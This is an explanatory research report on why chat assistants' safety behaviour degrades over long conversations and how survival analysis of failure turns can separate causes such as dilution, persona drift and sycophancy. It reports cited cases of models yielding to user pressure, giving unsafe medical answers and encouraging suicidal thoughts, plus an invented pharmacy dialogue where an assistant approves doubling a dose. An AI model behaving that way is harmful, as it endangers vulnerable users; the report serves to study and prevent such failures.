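# What the timing of safety failures in long conversations shows about their causes

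## Long conversations, safety failures and their possible causes

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a token). Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, correct false beliefs and point people in crisis towards help. Sometimes that behaviour holds for much of a long conversation and then fails. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT may at first give a hotline number to a user who mentions suicidal intent, but after a long exchange may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. As the exchange grows, OpenAI wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates the company has since released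 for risk that emerges over time.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for late failures, and the remedy depends on which one is right. Repeating the safety rules every few turns should help if the rules have lost their effect on the model, but may do little if the user's persistence is causing the failure. If every reply carries the same small risk, length is not the cause, and the remedy is to lower the risk per reply. The turn at which a failure happens is one of the few clues to its cause that anyone can read from a transcript, but how much it reveals depends on how chat models work.

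### How a chat model writes a reply

In this report, a *turn* is one user message together with the model's reply to it. Some papers count differently. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls each message a turn and each pair a round, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) counts fourteen messages from each side as 28 turns. Failure times from different studies therefore have to be converted to the same unit before they are compared.

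The *context* is all the text that the model can read when it writes its next reply. It usually starts with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, followed by every message and reply so far. Most chat systems keep no other memory. Barry and Hines (2026) explain in *Mutable Transcripts* that the software sends the whole transcript to the model again with each new question, so the text to process grows with every turn. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, tells programmers to add the model's last reply and the user's next message to the list of messages, then send the whole list. Programmers may also write the earlier "model" replies themselves, so an experimenter can delete, replace or invent a model's past replies and see what changes.

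Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the process as a formula:

r_t = f_θ(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

The reply r at turn t depends on the system prompt p, the history h of earlier messages and replies, and the newest user message u. θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. It has no subscript t because the weights do not change during a conversation; the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about calls to a model in general. Any difference between turn 2 and turn 20 must therefore come from p, h, u or chance. Chance plays a role because the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Li and colleagues sampled this way, so the same context could lead to different replies, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues turned the randomness off.

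So a change in the model's behavior over turns comes from the text in the context or from random sampling. OpenAI's remark about degrading safety training must mean that the training has less effect on replies within a particular long conversation. The training itself does not fade, since the same model, asked the same thing in a new conversation, is as likely to give a good answer as before.

In commercial products, a change of behaviour during a conversation may come from a switch between models. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model, so a ChatGPT user may get replies from two models in one conversation. This problem may affect records from consumer apps, but it doesn't affect tests that call a single model directly.

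### Attention, activations and safety training

*Attention* is the step in which the model draws on earlier text. For each new token, it gives every earlier token a weight and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to one, so in a longer context more tokens share the same total. A model does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Li and colleagues tracked the share that went to the system prompt in one head of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one round to the next. If the number of tokens were the only cause, the share would have declined smoothly with every token, so the arrival of another speaker's text mattered too. Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to influence, because some tokens attract a lot of weight while carrying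 little information, as Xiang (2026) points out in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*.

*Activations* are the numbers the model computes to produce its next token, one long list per token at each layer of the network. Researchers can record them. Some concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and how far the activations lie along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can therefore look for changes inside the model before any appear in its replies.

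*Safety training* comes after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text to continue almost any text in almost any voice. The later stages, together called post-training, use example conversations and then comparisons between better and worse replies. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless Assistant. Refusing dangerous requests is part of that character. The training makes harmful replies improbable but not impossible, and how improbable depends on the context. When Lu and colleagues put harmful questions to three open models with nothing before them, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the replies were harmful. When a system prompt assigned the same models a villainous or extremist role, with no change to their weights, the figure rose to between 65% and 89%.

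### What counts as a failure

A *safety failure* is a reply that gives harmful help, endorses a harmful or false belief, or drops a safety rule the model was meant to keep. Research on long conversations measures four kinds of behaviour, only some of which meet this definition.

Harmful compliance is the plainest kind of safety failure. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests how models respond to users who say they intend to treat themselves. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of its 4,000 conversations, and every model responded unsafely more often to the second user message than to the first. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third reply, so the *failure turn*, the first turn at which a failure occurs, need not mark a lasting change in behaviour.

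Endorsement of false or harmful beliefs is harder to score, because the damage often lies in tone. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) reports that in about half of the violations in simulated mental-health dialogues, the model reassured the user with a certainty it could not have. In others, it took on a professional's role or encouraged the user to depend on it, and in a small number it approved of self-harm.

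A third group of studies tests whether a model abandons a correct answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a multiple-choice question, then object without giving a reason and record whether the answer changes. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures when such changes happen, using 36,951 turns from nine models under adversarial questioning.

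The fourth behaviour is forgetting an instruction. Li and colleagues gave models system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and used a program to check how well the replies followed them in each round of an eight-round conversation. Compliance fell markedly within the eight rounds.

Evidence of the last two kinds bears on safety only indirectly. Dropping a correct answer to an exam question does no harm by itself, and a model that gives way on facts may still refuse to help with a weapon. Forgetting instructions can even make a model safer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned seven models fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, the models kept to their characters less and refused more unsafe requests, moving towards the refusal rates of the same models with no character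 assigned. They became safer because their trained behaviour was safer than the assigned role. But if a safety rule is itself in the system prompt, forgetting it would be a safety failure.

### Five candidate causes

- *Context dilution.* Early instructions stay in the context but lose influence as more text accumulates after them. A safety rule from the system prompt then has less and less effect on each reply.
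- *Persona drift.* The model moves away from its trained assistant character towards another, such as a confidant or a mystic. The new character may do things that the assistant would not.
- *Sycophancy.* The model agrees with the user or yields because of what the user wants, and not because of reasons or evidence. A long conversation gives the user time to make those wants plain and to insist on them.
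- *Evidence accumulation.* Each earlier exchange counts as evidence about how the model should behave next. A run of slightly improper replies makes a more improper one likelier.
- *Repeated chance.* Each turn carries the same small risk, and nothing in the model changes. Longer conversations fail more often only because they contain more turns.

There is some evidence for each of these. Xiang gave models pairs of different opening prompts followed by identical text, and found that the difference between the models' activations shrank as the text went on. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress in which the model's activations moved away from the Assistant end of their scale, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Habits Die Hard* that, across three model families, a behaviour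 tends to persist once it has appeared in a conversation.

Sycophancy is well documented, but researchers disagree about its origin. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after every stage of training. After training on example conversations, but before any training on human preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Yao and colleagues found that models already defer to a claim in the question straight after pretraining, but mostly don't drop an answer when the user objects, whereas every post-trained model they tested did. In Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, however, models fresh from pretraining gave up correct answers more often than the trained versions did. The methods differ enough to explain the conflicting results, since Yang and colleagues used escalating written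 rebuttals and Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. If Yao and colleagues are right, models learn to give in when pressed from the same training that teaches them to refuse.

The causes can also act together. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more when they had those interactions in context. Some models became more agreeable even with synthetic text unrelated to the user. The effects of length and sycophancy are therefore hard to separate, and Leins and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may worsen the fading of instructions.

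### One conversation, five explanations

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs an assistant whose system prompt forbids it to approve doses above the one on the label. At turn 1, a customer asks whether she may double her sleeping tablets, and the assistant declines and suggests she call the pharmacist. Over the next eighteen turns, she talks about night shifts, her sick father and a soup recipe. She writes that the assistant understands her better than her doctor does, and its replies become warm and familiar. At turn 8, it guesses what is wrong with her, and at turn 14, it compares her prescription with a friend's. She complains twice that it is being overcautious. At turn 20, she repeats her first question word for word, and the assistant replies that doubling the dose should be fine.

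The rule is now thousands of words back, which fits context dilution, and the assistant has come to write like an old friend, which fits persona drift. Her complaints are the kind of pressure that a sycophantic model yields to, and the replies at turns 8 and 14 are the precedents that evidence accumulation requires. Repeated chance could also explain the failure without any of these details. If the risk is a constant 2% per turn, about a third of twenty-turn conversations will contain at least one failure, and some of those failures will fall on turn 20.

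The first and last questions in the example are identical, but in most real data the later questions may just be harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built on real patients' follow-up questions, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with verified answers from physicians, and performance still fell at later turns. For most models, question difficulty accounted for at least 86% of the decline. For some, it accounted for more than all of the decline, because they did worse with the physicians' answers than with their own earlier replies.

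Rerunning the pharmacy conversation with one change might show what caused the failure, which rereading the transcript will not do. The change could be restating the rule at turn 19, cutting the complaints, or removing the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a test that removed the model's past replies from the context in conversations where the user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece. This restored part of the lost performance, and in many of the recovered cases the replies had been confusing the model.

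### Early or late, gradual or sudden

Discussions of timing often confuse when a failure occurs in a conversation with whether it develops gradually or suddenly. Researchers describe when failures occur using survival curves (the share of conversations still without a failure at each turn) and hazards (the risk of failure at a given turn among conversations that have not yet had one). Both gradual and sudden failures can occur early or late, so a late failure does not necessarily follow a gradual decline.

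Slow change does not have to end in a late failure. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) describe drift as a slow erosion of the user's original intent, but when they measured how far models strayed from a stronger reference model, the distance settled around a stable level.

A sudden failure, for its part, can have a long hidden approach. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled a model's context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as, say, a narcissist would. The chance that the model's next answer matched that personality rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off. Yao and colleagues give a simple reason why visible behaviour can lag behind. They call the lead of the model's own answer over the user's suggestion the gap, and the amount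 by which the suggestion cuts that lead the push. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose that a gap of 3 shrank by 0.5 with every objection. Five objections would change nothing that a reader could see, and the sixth could flip the answer. (They measured single suggestions, so the adding up is an assumption.)

A late, sudden failure may also occur without any gradual drift beforehand. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. They interpret this to mean that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model stood a turn earlier. If so, a destabilising message first sent at turn 20 could cause a failure that the same message would have caused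 at turn 2. However, they note that people seldom write such a message without the earlier turns that led up to it.

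## How to read the turn of first failure

Researchers can narrow down the causes of failure by studying several hundred failure turns, provided that they also count the conversations that never failed. A single transcript cannot show why a conversation failed at turn 20. The methods come from survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study deaths and machine breakdowns.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

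Write T for the failure turn of a conversation. The hazard at turn t is

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

The upright bar means "given that". A conversation gets past turn 3 only if it gets past turns 1, 2 and 3, so the height of the survival curve after turn t, S(t), is a running product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

*Time-To-Inconsistency* uses the same definitions for wrong answers under pressure.

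Many conversations end before any failure because the user leaves or the test stops. These conversations are censored, meaning we know only that their failure turn lies beyond the last turn observed. Dropping them would make the model look less safe than it is, since only failures would remain, and counting them as permanently safe would make it look safer than it is. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. If n conversations reach a turn without failing and d of them fail there, the estimated hazard is d/n, and multiplying 1 − d/n across successive turns gives the survival curve. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to ten-turn safety tests, and *CulSTAR* (2026) applies it to whether a model's replies stay consistent with a cultural setting.

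Here is the arithmetic for 100 invented conversations:

| Turn | Running without failure (n) | First failures (d) | Hazard (d/n) | Survival | Conversations that then end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 81% | 24 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 73% | 27 |

The hazard is 10% at every turn, so the model does not become less likely to fail as the conversation goes on. Failures drop from ten to six to three because fewer conversations are left. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 73% of conversations would get through three turns without a failure, which is lower than the 81% suggested by the total of 19 failures in 100 conversations.

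The estimate is right only if the conversations that end early would have failed later at the same rate as those that go on. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many replies to one prompt a model writes before the first unsafe one. They meet the condition by deciding, before they see any replies, how many to sample. Researchers can't fix the length of real users' conversations in advance. A user who gets a firm refusal may leave, while a user the model has begun to indulge may stay for another fifty turns.

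The turn of first failure also depends on which turns are counted. *CulSTAR* counts only turns where a given cultural detail applies. In the pharmacy example, the assistant had no occasion to approve a dose in most of the twenty turns, so getting through them is little evidence that it was following the rule. If only requests to double the dose are counted, the assistant failed at the second one.

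### Constant risk

Repeated chance, meaning the same chance of failure at every turn, is a good starting assumption because it doesn't require the model to change during the conversation. Ord (2025) proposed it for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He compared it to radioactive decay, in which an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on its age.

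If every turn carries a 5% risk of failure, the chance of getting through ten turns is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. So 40% of conversations fail by turn 10 and 64% by turn 20, even though the model isn't getting worse as the conversation goes on.

If the chance of failure is 5% at every turn, the mean failure turn is 1/0.05, or 20, but the most common failure turn is the first. At turn 1, 5% of all conversations fail. Only the remaining 95% can fail at turn 2, so 4.75% of all conversations fail then, and by turn 20 the share falls to 1.9%. A model whose risk of failure never changes would therefore produce the most failures at the first turn and fewer at each later turn.

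The mean turn of first failure also depends on when the test stops. For this model, the observed failures would come at turn 5.1 on average in a ten-turn test and at turn 8.8 in a twenty-turn test. Differences in the mean between tests of different lengths therefore mostly reflect the length of the tests.

### Mixtures

Constant risk gives a flat hazard if the risk is the same in every conversation. If it differs between conversations, the hazard can also fall without the model becoming safer as a conversation goes on. Suppose that half of all conversations carry a 30% risk per turn, perhaps because the user wants something dangerous, and the other half carry 2%. The hazard starts at 16% and falls towards 2%, because the high-risk conversations tend to fail early and most of those that remain are low-risk.

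| Turn | Risky share of conversations still running | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 42% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 34% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 5% | 3.3% |

The rate of first failure can fall in later turns even if no conversation becomes safer, because the riskier conversations fail early and drop out. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same effect in released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This could happen even if no individual's risk ever changed, as long as some are reformed and others are incorrigible.

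This kind of sorting can hide a growing risk. If half of the conversations are immune and the rest carry a risk of 5% at turn 1, 10% at turn 2, 15% at turn 3 and so on, the pooled hazard climbs to about 9% at turns 5 and 6, then falls to 3% at turn 10, even though the risk for each remaining vulnerable conversation has reached 50%. Vaupel and Yashin use this pattern to warn against inferring a "seven-year itch" from divorce rates.

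Pooling several models has similar effects. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can eat one marshmallow at any time or get two by waiting for 20 steps. Across 84,540 runs, 6.2% of the agents gave in at step 1. After that, only about 0.7% of those still waiting gave in at each step. But some models had a nearly flat hazard, others failed mostly at the start, and two had a second wave of failures late on. Of the 13,780 failures the study classified, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accounted for 4,545 and GPT-4o-mini for 15.

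The agents' stated reasons also shifted, from craving in early failures towards fatigue and calculation in late ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were repeating how people talk about waiting rather than wearing out. Some of the shift may again be due to sorting, since agents told to play a child failed far more often than those told to play an adult, and cited craving in 54% of their failures.

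Researchers who study how agents cope with longer tasks have run into the same problem. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A reanalysis had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if risk is constant and is smaller if risk falls, and the agents' values of k clustered around 0.6. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a k below 1 does not establish that risk falls within a task. If tasks differ in difficulty, a risk that falls, stays level or rises within each task can produce exactly the same pooled curve. When Zhao simulated a constant risk on tasks of varied difficulty, the fit gave k = 0.53. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the original paper.

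When a model attempts a test problem repeatedly, the chance that it has still not solved the problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, according to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The average failure rate across all problems falls much more slowly, because the hardest problems come to dominate it.

Mixing conversations with different risks can make the pooled hazard fall, but it can't make it rise if the risk in each conversation is constant or falling. If every conversation in a test continues until it fails or the test ends, a rising hazard therefore means that at least some conversations became riskier, though perhaps only because the later questions were harder. In records of real use, a rise is weaker evidence, since the safer conversations may have ended sooner.

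### Averages that look smooth and scores that look sudden

Suppose ten conversations each switch from entirely safe replies to entirely unsafe ones and stay unsafe. The first switches at turn 3, the second at turn 4, and so on up to turn 12. The average safety score then falls by ten percentage points a turn, even though no single conversation declined gradually.

Plotting each conversation separately reveals the jumps. Aligning the conversations at the failure turn also reveals them, but it can create false jumps too. If scores vary at random, a turn chosen for its low score will look worse than its neighbours. Replies in *TAF-MED* did fluctuate, with a safe reply sometimes following an unsafe one.

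A yes/no criterion has the opposite effect and makes slow changes look sudden. In *SaFeR-Steer*, each reply gets a score from −3 to 3, and the first score below 2 counts as the failure. If a model started at 2.9 and lost 0.1 every turn, it would fail at turn 11, even though its score fell no more on that turn than on any other. With a cutoff of 1, the same model would fail at turn 21. If instead its score had dropped from 2.9 to 0 in a single turn, both cutoffs would give the same failure turn. Changing the cutoff is therefore an easy way to tell a gradual decline from a sudden drop. *SaFeR-Steer* does vary its cutoff, but to check that the trained model keeps its lead over the original one.

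Text generation can make a gradual change look sudden. With randomness turned off, the software always picks the most probable next token, so in a choice between "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" can rise from 10% to 49% while the reply stays "no". Sampling many random replies from the same context at each turn reveals the rise. Testing theories that predict a sudden jump in the probability itself requires measurements at least this fine.

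### Totals that grow with survival

Longer conversations contain more complaints, changes of topic, reminders and other events, so any total counted over a whole conversation will tend to be larger when the model first fails later.

Suppose again that each turn carries a 5% risk of failure, and also a 10% chance that the software inserts a safety reminder that has no effect. Over twenty turns, 87% of the conversations without a reminder fail, compared with 52% of those with at least one. The reminder looks effective only because a conversation that failed at turn 2 had little time to receive one.

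Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists must survive until the award to count as winners, so a study that follows them from the date of their discovery counts toward the winners' survival the years before the award, when by definition they could not have died.

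*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a Canadian study that followed 22,620 patients after they left hospital with chronic lung disease. The study counted patients as users if they filled a prescription for an inhaled steroid within 90 days. The users' risk of death appeared to be 29% lower. But patients who died in the first weeks had less time to fill a prescription, so they were more likely to count as non-users.

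*Time-To-Inconsistency* finds that accumulated topic change protects against failure, but this finding is open to the same doubt wherever it rests on summaries of whole conversations. A running total that stops at the current turn avoids counting turns that had not happened yet. Researchers can also group conversations by their first five turns and then compare only what happens later in those that got that far. Yang and colleagues point out that, with this method, early events may have affected which conversations survived to be compared. The cleanest solution for an experimenter is to wait until turn 5 and then randomly assign the reminder among the surviving conversations.

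### What short tests miss

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had agents follow a chain in which each step revealed only the next. The open model Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four steps, 87% of those with eight and 13% of those with sixteen. A test that stopped at four steps would have shown no failures. A constant risk of failure at each step does not fit these results, because a risk high enough to leave 13% of runs intact after sixteen steps would have left only about 60% intact after four.

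Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence of a rising hazard. That inference is doubtful because the same paper finds that an agent rarely recovers from its first mistake. Most later steps in that run will then be wrong too, so accuracy across all runs would decline even if the hazard were constant. A test for a rising hazard has to include only runs with no mistake so far.

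Detecting rare failures requires many conversations as well as long ones. If 100 conversations pass a given turn without a failure, the true risk at that turn could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a risk of 3% per turn, 46% of conversations would fail within twenty turns. Davidov and colleagues consider unsafe replies that have a one-in-a-million probability, and a sample of ten replies will almost certainly miss them.

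### Comparisons that can separate causes

When each individual can fail only once, a real change in risk over time and a hidden mixture of individuals with different risks may explain the data equally well (Balan and Putter, 2019, *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*). Researchers need several related observations to tell the two apart. They can get these from a model by sending it the same user messages again, which has no equivalent for medical patients.

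In the mixture of 30% and 2% risks, 54% of conversations get through five turns. If all conversations were alike, two runs of the same script would both get through 29% of the time (0.54 squared). In the mixture, both get through 42% of the time, because the low-risk scripts tend to succeed twice. Repeated runs of real agents show a similar pattern. Zhao cites an analysis of tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Two runs per script may be too few, though. In Balan and Putter's simulations, an effect that really changed over time was often mistaken for a hidden mixture when groups were small, and less often as group size grew towards ten.

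Researchers can also estimate the risk at each turn of a single conversation, without mixing in other conversations. They freeze the transcript before each reply, draw a hundred replies from that context, and record how many are unsafe. If the risk stays at 2% throughout, chance over many turns is enough to explain a failure. If the risk climbs, something in the text is raising it, and the turn-by-turn estimates show whether the change was gradual.

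Researchers need matched controls to find out what in the text causes the failure. The simplest is to send the final message in a new conversation. If the model fails just as often there, the earlier turns did not matter. If it fails less often, researchers can then change one part of the history and keep the rest the same, including the length. For example, they should replace a user's complaints with neutral messages of the same length, because deleting the complaints would also shorten the context.

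Changing only one thing at a time is hard. Mittal gave agents the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all in a single message. Success declined with the number of operations at about the same rate in the first and last versions, and faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier working, and losing those useful notes could have hidden a benefit from having less text.

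Comparing short tasks with long ones has a further problem. Zhao ran the same task at two lengths and scored only the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, with two open models, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. Part of what looks like decline over a long task was therefore lower accuracy from the start, and longer lists in the prompt seem to have been the largest single reason. Scripted conversations largely avoid this problem. Unless the system prompt or the user mentions the length, nothing at turn 3 indicates whether the conversation will last five turns or fifty, so the first ten turns of a long script are a fair sample of a ten-turn conversation.

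A remedy can prevent a failure without showing what caused it, even in a well-controlled test. If restating the safety rule at turn 19 prevents a failure at turn 20, the rule may have lost its influence, or the reminder may have outweighed the user's pressure. It helps to also test the suspected cause at the beginning of the conversation. If three complaints at turn 2 produce the failure that otherwise came at turn 20, the failure did not require a long conversation.

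## What theory predicts about timing

The turn at which a model fails can test a theory only if the theory specifies what brings failure closer, whether that is more text, more precedents, more pressure, or just more replies. The repeated-chance theory assumes only the constant hazard described above. Context dilution and evidence accumulation each have their own formula, which researchers have compared with measurements on real models. The predictions for persona drift and sycophancy are informal.

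### An instruction's share of attention

In the simplest version of dilution, the model spreads its attention evenly over the whole context. An instruction of P tokens then has a share of

P / (P + t)

after t further tokens. For a 500-token instruction, that is 50% after 500 tokens, 10% after 4,500 and 5% after 9,500. The share halves over the first 500 tokens, takes another 1,000 to halve again, and then another 2,000. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the share falls by 90 percentage points over nine turns and by only five over the next ten. Dilution of this kind is a better explanation for trouble at turn 3 than for a first failure at turn 20.

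A safety rule is often one sentence in a much longer system prompt. Its share of the attention halves each time the context doubles in length, so the starting length matters. A 20-token rule in a 200-token prompt starts with 10% of the attention and has 0.4% after 4,800 more tokens. In a 5,000-token prompt, the same rule starts at 0.4% and falls to 0.2% after another 5,000 tokens. With a long system prompt, the rule's influence should therefore be weak from the first turn and change little afterward.

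If a model attends evenly to all the text in its context, position makes no difference, so repeating a 500-token instruction after 9,500 tokens of other text raises its share of attention from 5% to only 9.5%. If a single reminder fully restores the instructed behaviour, either the model gives recent text extra weight or the reminder works for some other reason.

The formula covers only instructions in the context. Safety training changes the model's weights, so dilution alone does not predict that a trained refusal will weaken. The formula applies most directly to rules a deployer writes into the system prompt.

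### Uneven attention

Real models spread attention unevenly. They give each earlier token a score, and the token's weight is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that a fixed opening's share of attention still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of tokens, if the scores have the same distribution at every position. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that every token's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n as long as the scores stay between fixed limits.

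The proof's cap on each weight can take effect only in very long contexts. If the highest and lowest scores differ by 5, the cap is 148/n, where n is the number of tokens in the context, so it has no effect in contexts shorter than 148 tokens. If they differ by 17, the cap is about 24 million/n, which has no effect below about 24 million tokens.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives an exact expression for the weight of one token in a context of L tokens:

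1 / (1 + (L − 1) r)

Here r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to this one. If a token has a hundred times the average weight of the others, r is 0.01, and the token gets 50% of the attention at about 100 tokens, 9% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000. An important token starts with a much larger share, but that share eventually falls along the same kind of curve. With r held constant, a curve of this form explained 91% to 94% of the variation in measured attention.

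A model can avoid the decline if the important token's lead in score keeps growing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the length, or by 2.3 for every tenfold increase. An attention head that had learned to do this for safety rules would keep their share of attention steady regardless of the number of tokens.

The content of the added text may also matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that when a model has to retrieve a fact from a long text, most of the loss that grows with length comes from rival statements. But an earlier experiment that the paper discusses hid every distracting token from the model's attention while keeping positions the same, and accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens.

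In the pharmacy example, the soup recipe is neutral filler, while the complaints about overcaution compete with the rule. If competition matters most, a few hundred tokens of complaints should weaken adherence to the rule more than several thousand tokens of recipes. This prediction extrapolates from finding a fact to obeying a rule, which is a different task.

### How long a prompt leaves a trace

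Attention shares measure how much the model attends to a prompt, which may differ from how much the prompt still affects it. Xiang measured the effect more directly, using the pairs of prompts described earlier. In one pair, the prompts differed only in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris, and both were followed by the same Wikipedia text. The *prompt offset* is the difference between the two runs' activations at a given point in that text, and any offset that remains must come from the prompt.

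The offset shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt. The even-attention formula predicts a long-run exponent of 1, so that ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the offset. Beyond the first couple of layers, trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7, so ten times as much text left between 20% and 28%. Training had sped up the decline, since the same architectures with random weights had exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5, which left between 32% and 63%.

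How much the two prompts differed hardly affected the rate of fading. In a late layer of one trained model, the exponent was 0.69 when the prompts differed by a single word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences. Fading was somewhat slower for paraphrases, with an exponent of 0.59.

Xiang distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can affect a later token, which may help explain why the prompt's effect fades more slowly than 1/t. The model can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to intervening tokens whose activations already carry traces of the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. In an untrained model, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the offset remaining late in the passage, in every measured layer after the first. Training weakened relay.

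Attention weights are a poor measure of influence for two reasons. Some tokens attract weight while carrying little information, and later tokens can relay information from the prompt even when the model gives the prompt itself almost no attention. In the model that Xiang followed through training, attention to the prompt predicted the rate of forgetting only around steps 512 to 1,000 of 143,000. A drop in attention to a system prompt, such as the one Li and colleagues recorded, is therefore weak evidence that the prompt has lost its effect.

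Xiang also proved an upper limit on the offset. For a model with L layers, it is a constant times

P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

so in the long run the offset must fall almost as fast as 1/t. At realistic lengths, the limit is too loose to be useful. With 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, the term in brackets, raised to its power, is already about 10¹⁴. The constant is enormous too, because it depends on the spread of attention scores, which had a median of 17 to 18 in the early layers of a trained model. For a prompt of 28 tokens, the limit would start to say something only after hundreds of millions of tokens. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are measurements that the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts.

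An intervention gives better evidence that dilution causes the forgetting. Xiang raised the attention scores of prompt tokens by an amount that grew with the length of the text, enough to cancel the decline that even attention would produce. In a late layer of the trained model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt, which lowered the exponent only to 0.53. Both boosts made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity by 16% for the prompt and 10% for the control text.

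It is unclear how far this applies to chat assistants. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, the passages were at most 2,048 tokens long, and the models in the offset measurements had no chat training. The prompts were ordinary sentences that didn't include a rule to follow.

Xiang tested one instruction in conversation, telling a small chat model to answer only in French while the user wrote in English for eight turns. Without a boost to the model's attention to the instruction, the share of French fell from 0.90 in the first reply to between 0.81 and 0.87 in later replies. Boosting attention seemed to help, but a boost that grew with the text did no better than a constant one. If the only problem were that attention to the instruction is diluted as the text grows, the growing boost should have worked better, although 32 conversations per condition are too few to rule out a modest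 advantage.

When a model writes its own continuation, its output can also preserve information about the prompt. Xiang let models write freely and then tried to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the prompt's wording and genre could no longer be recovered, but its language could still be identified more than 80% of the time. A model that starts in French usually continues in French because its earlier output is part of the context it uses to predict the next token.

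The same may be true of safety rules. A rule that shapes every reply, such as "always recommend seeing a doctor", would give the model many examples to follow. The pharmacy's rule about doses came up once in nineteen turns and gave it only one example, a refusal. If this reasoning is right, rarely used rules should be the most vulnerable to dilution, and a test that triggers the rule at every turn would underestimate the problem.

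### From fading influence to a failure turn

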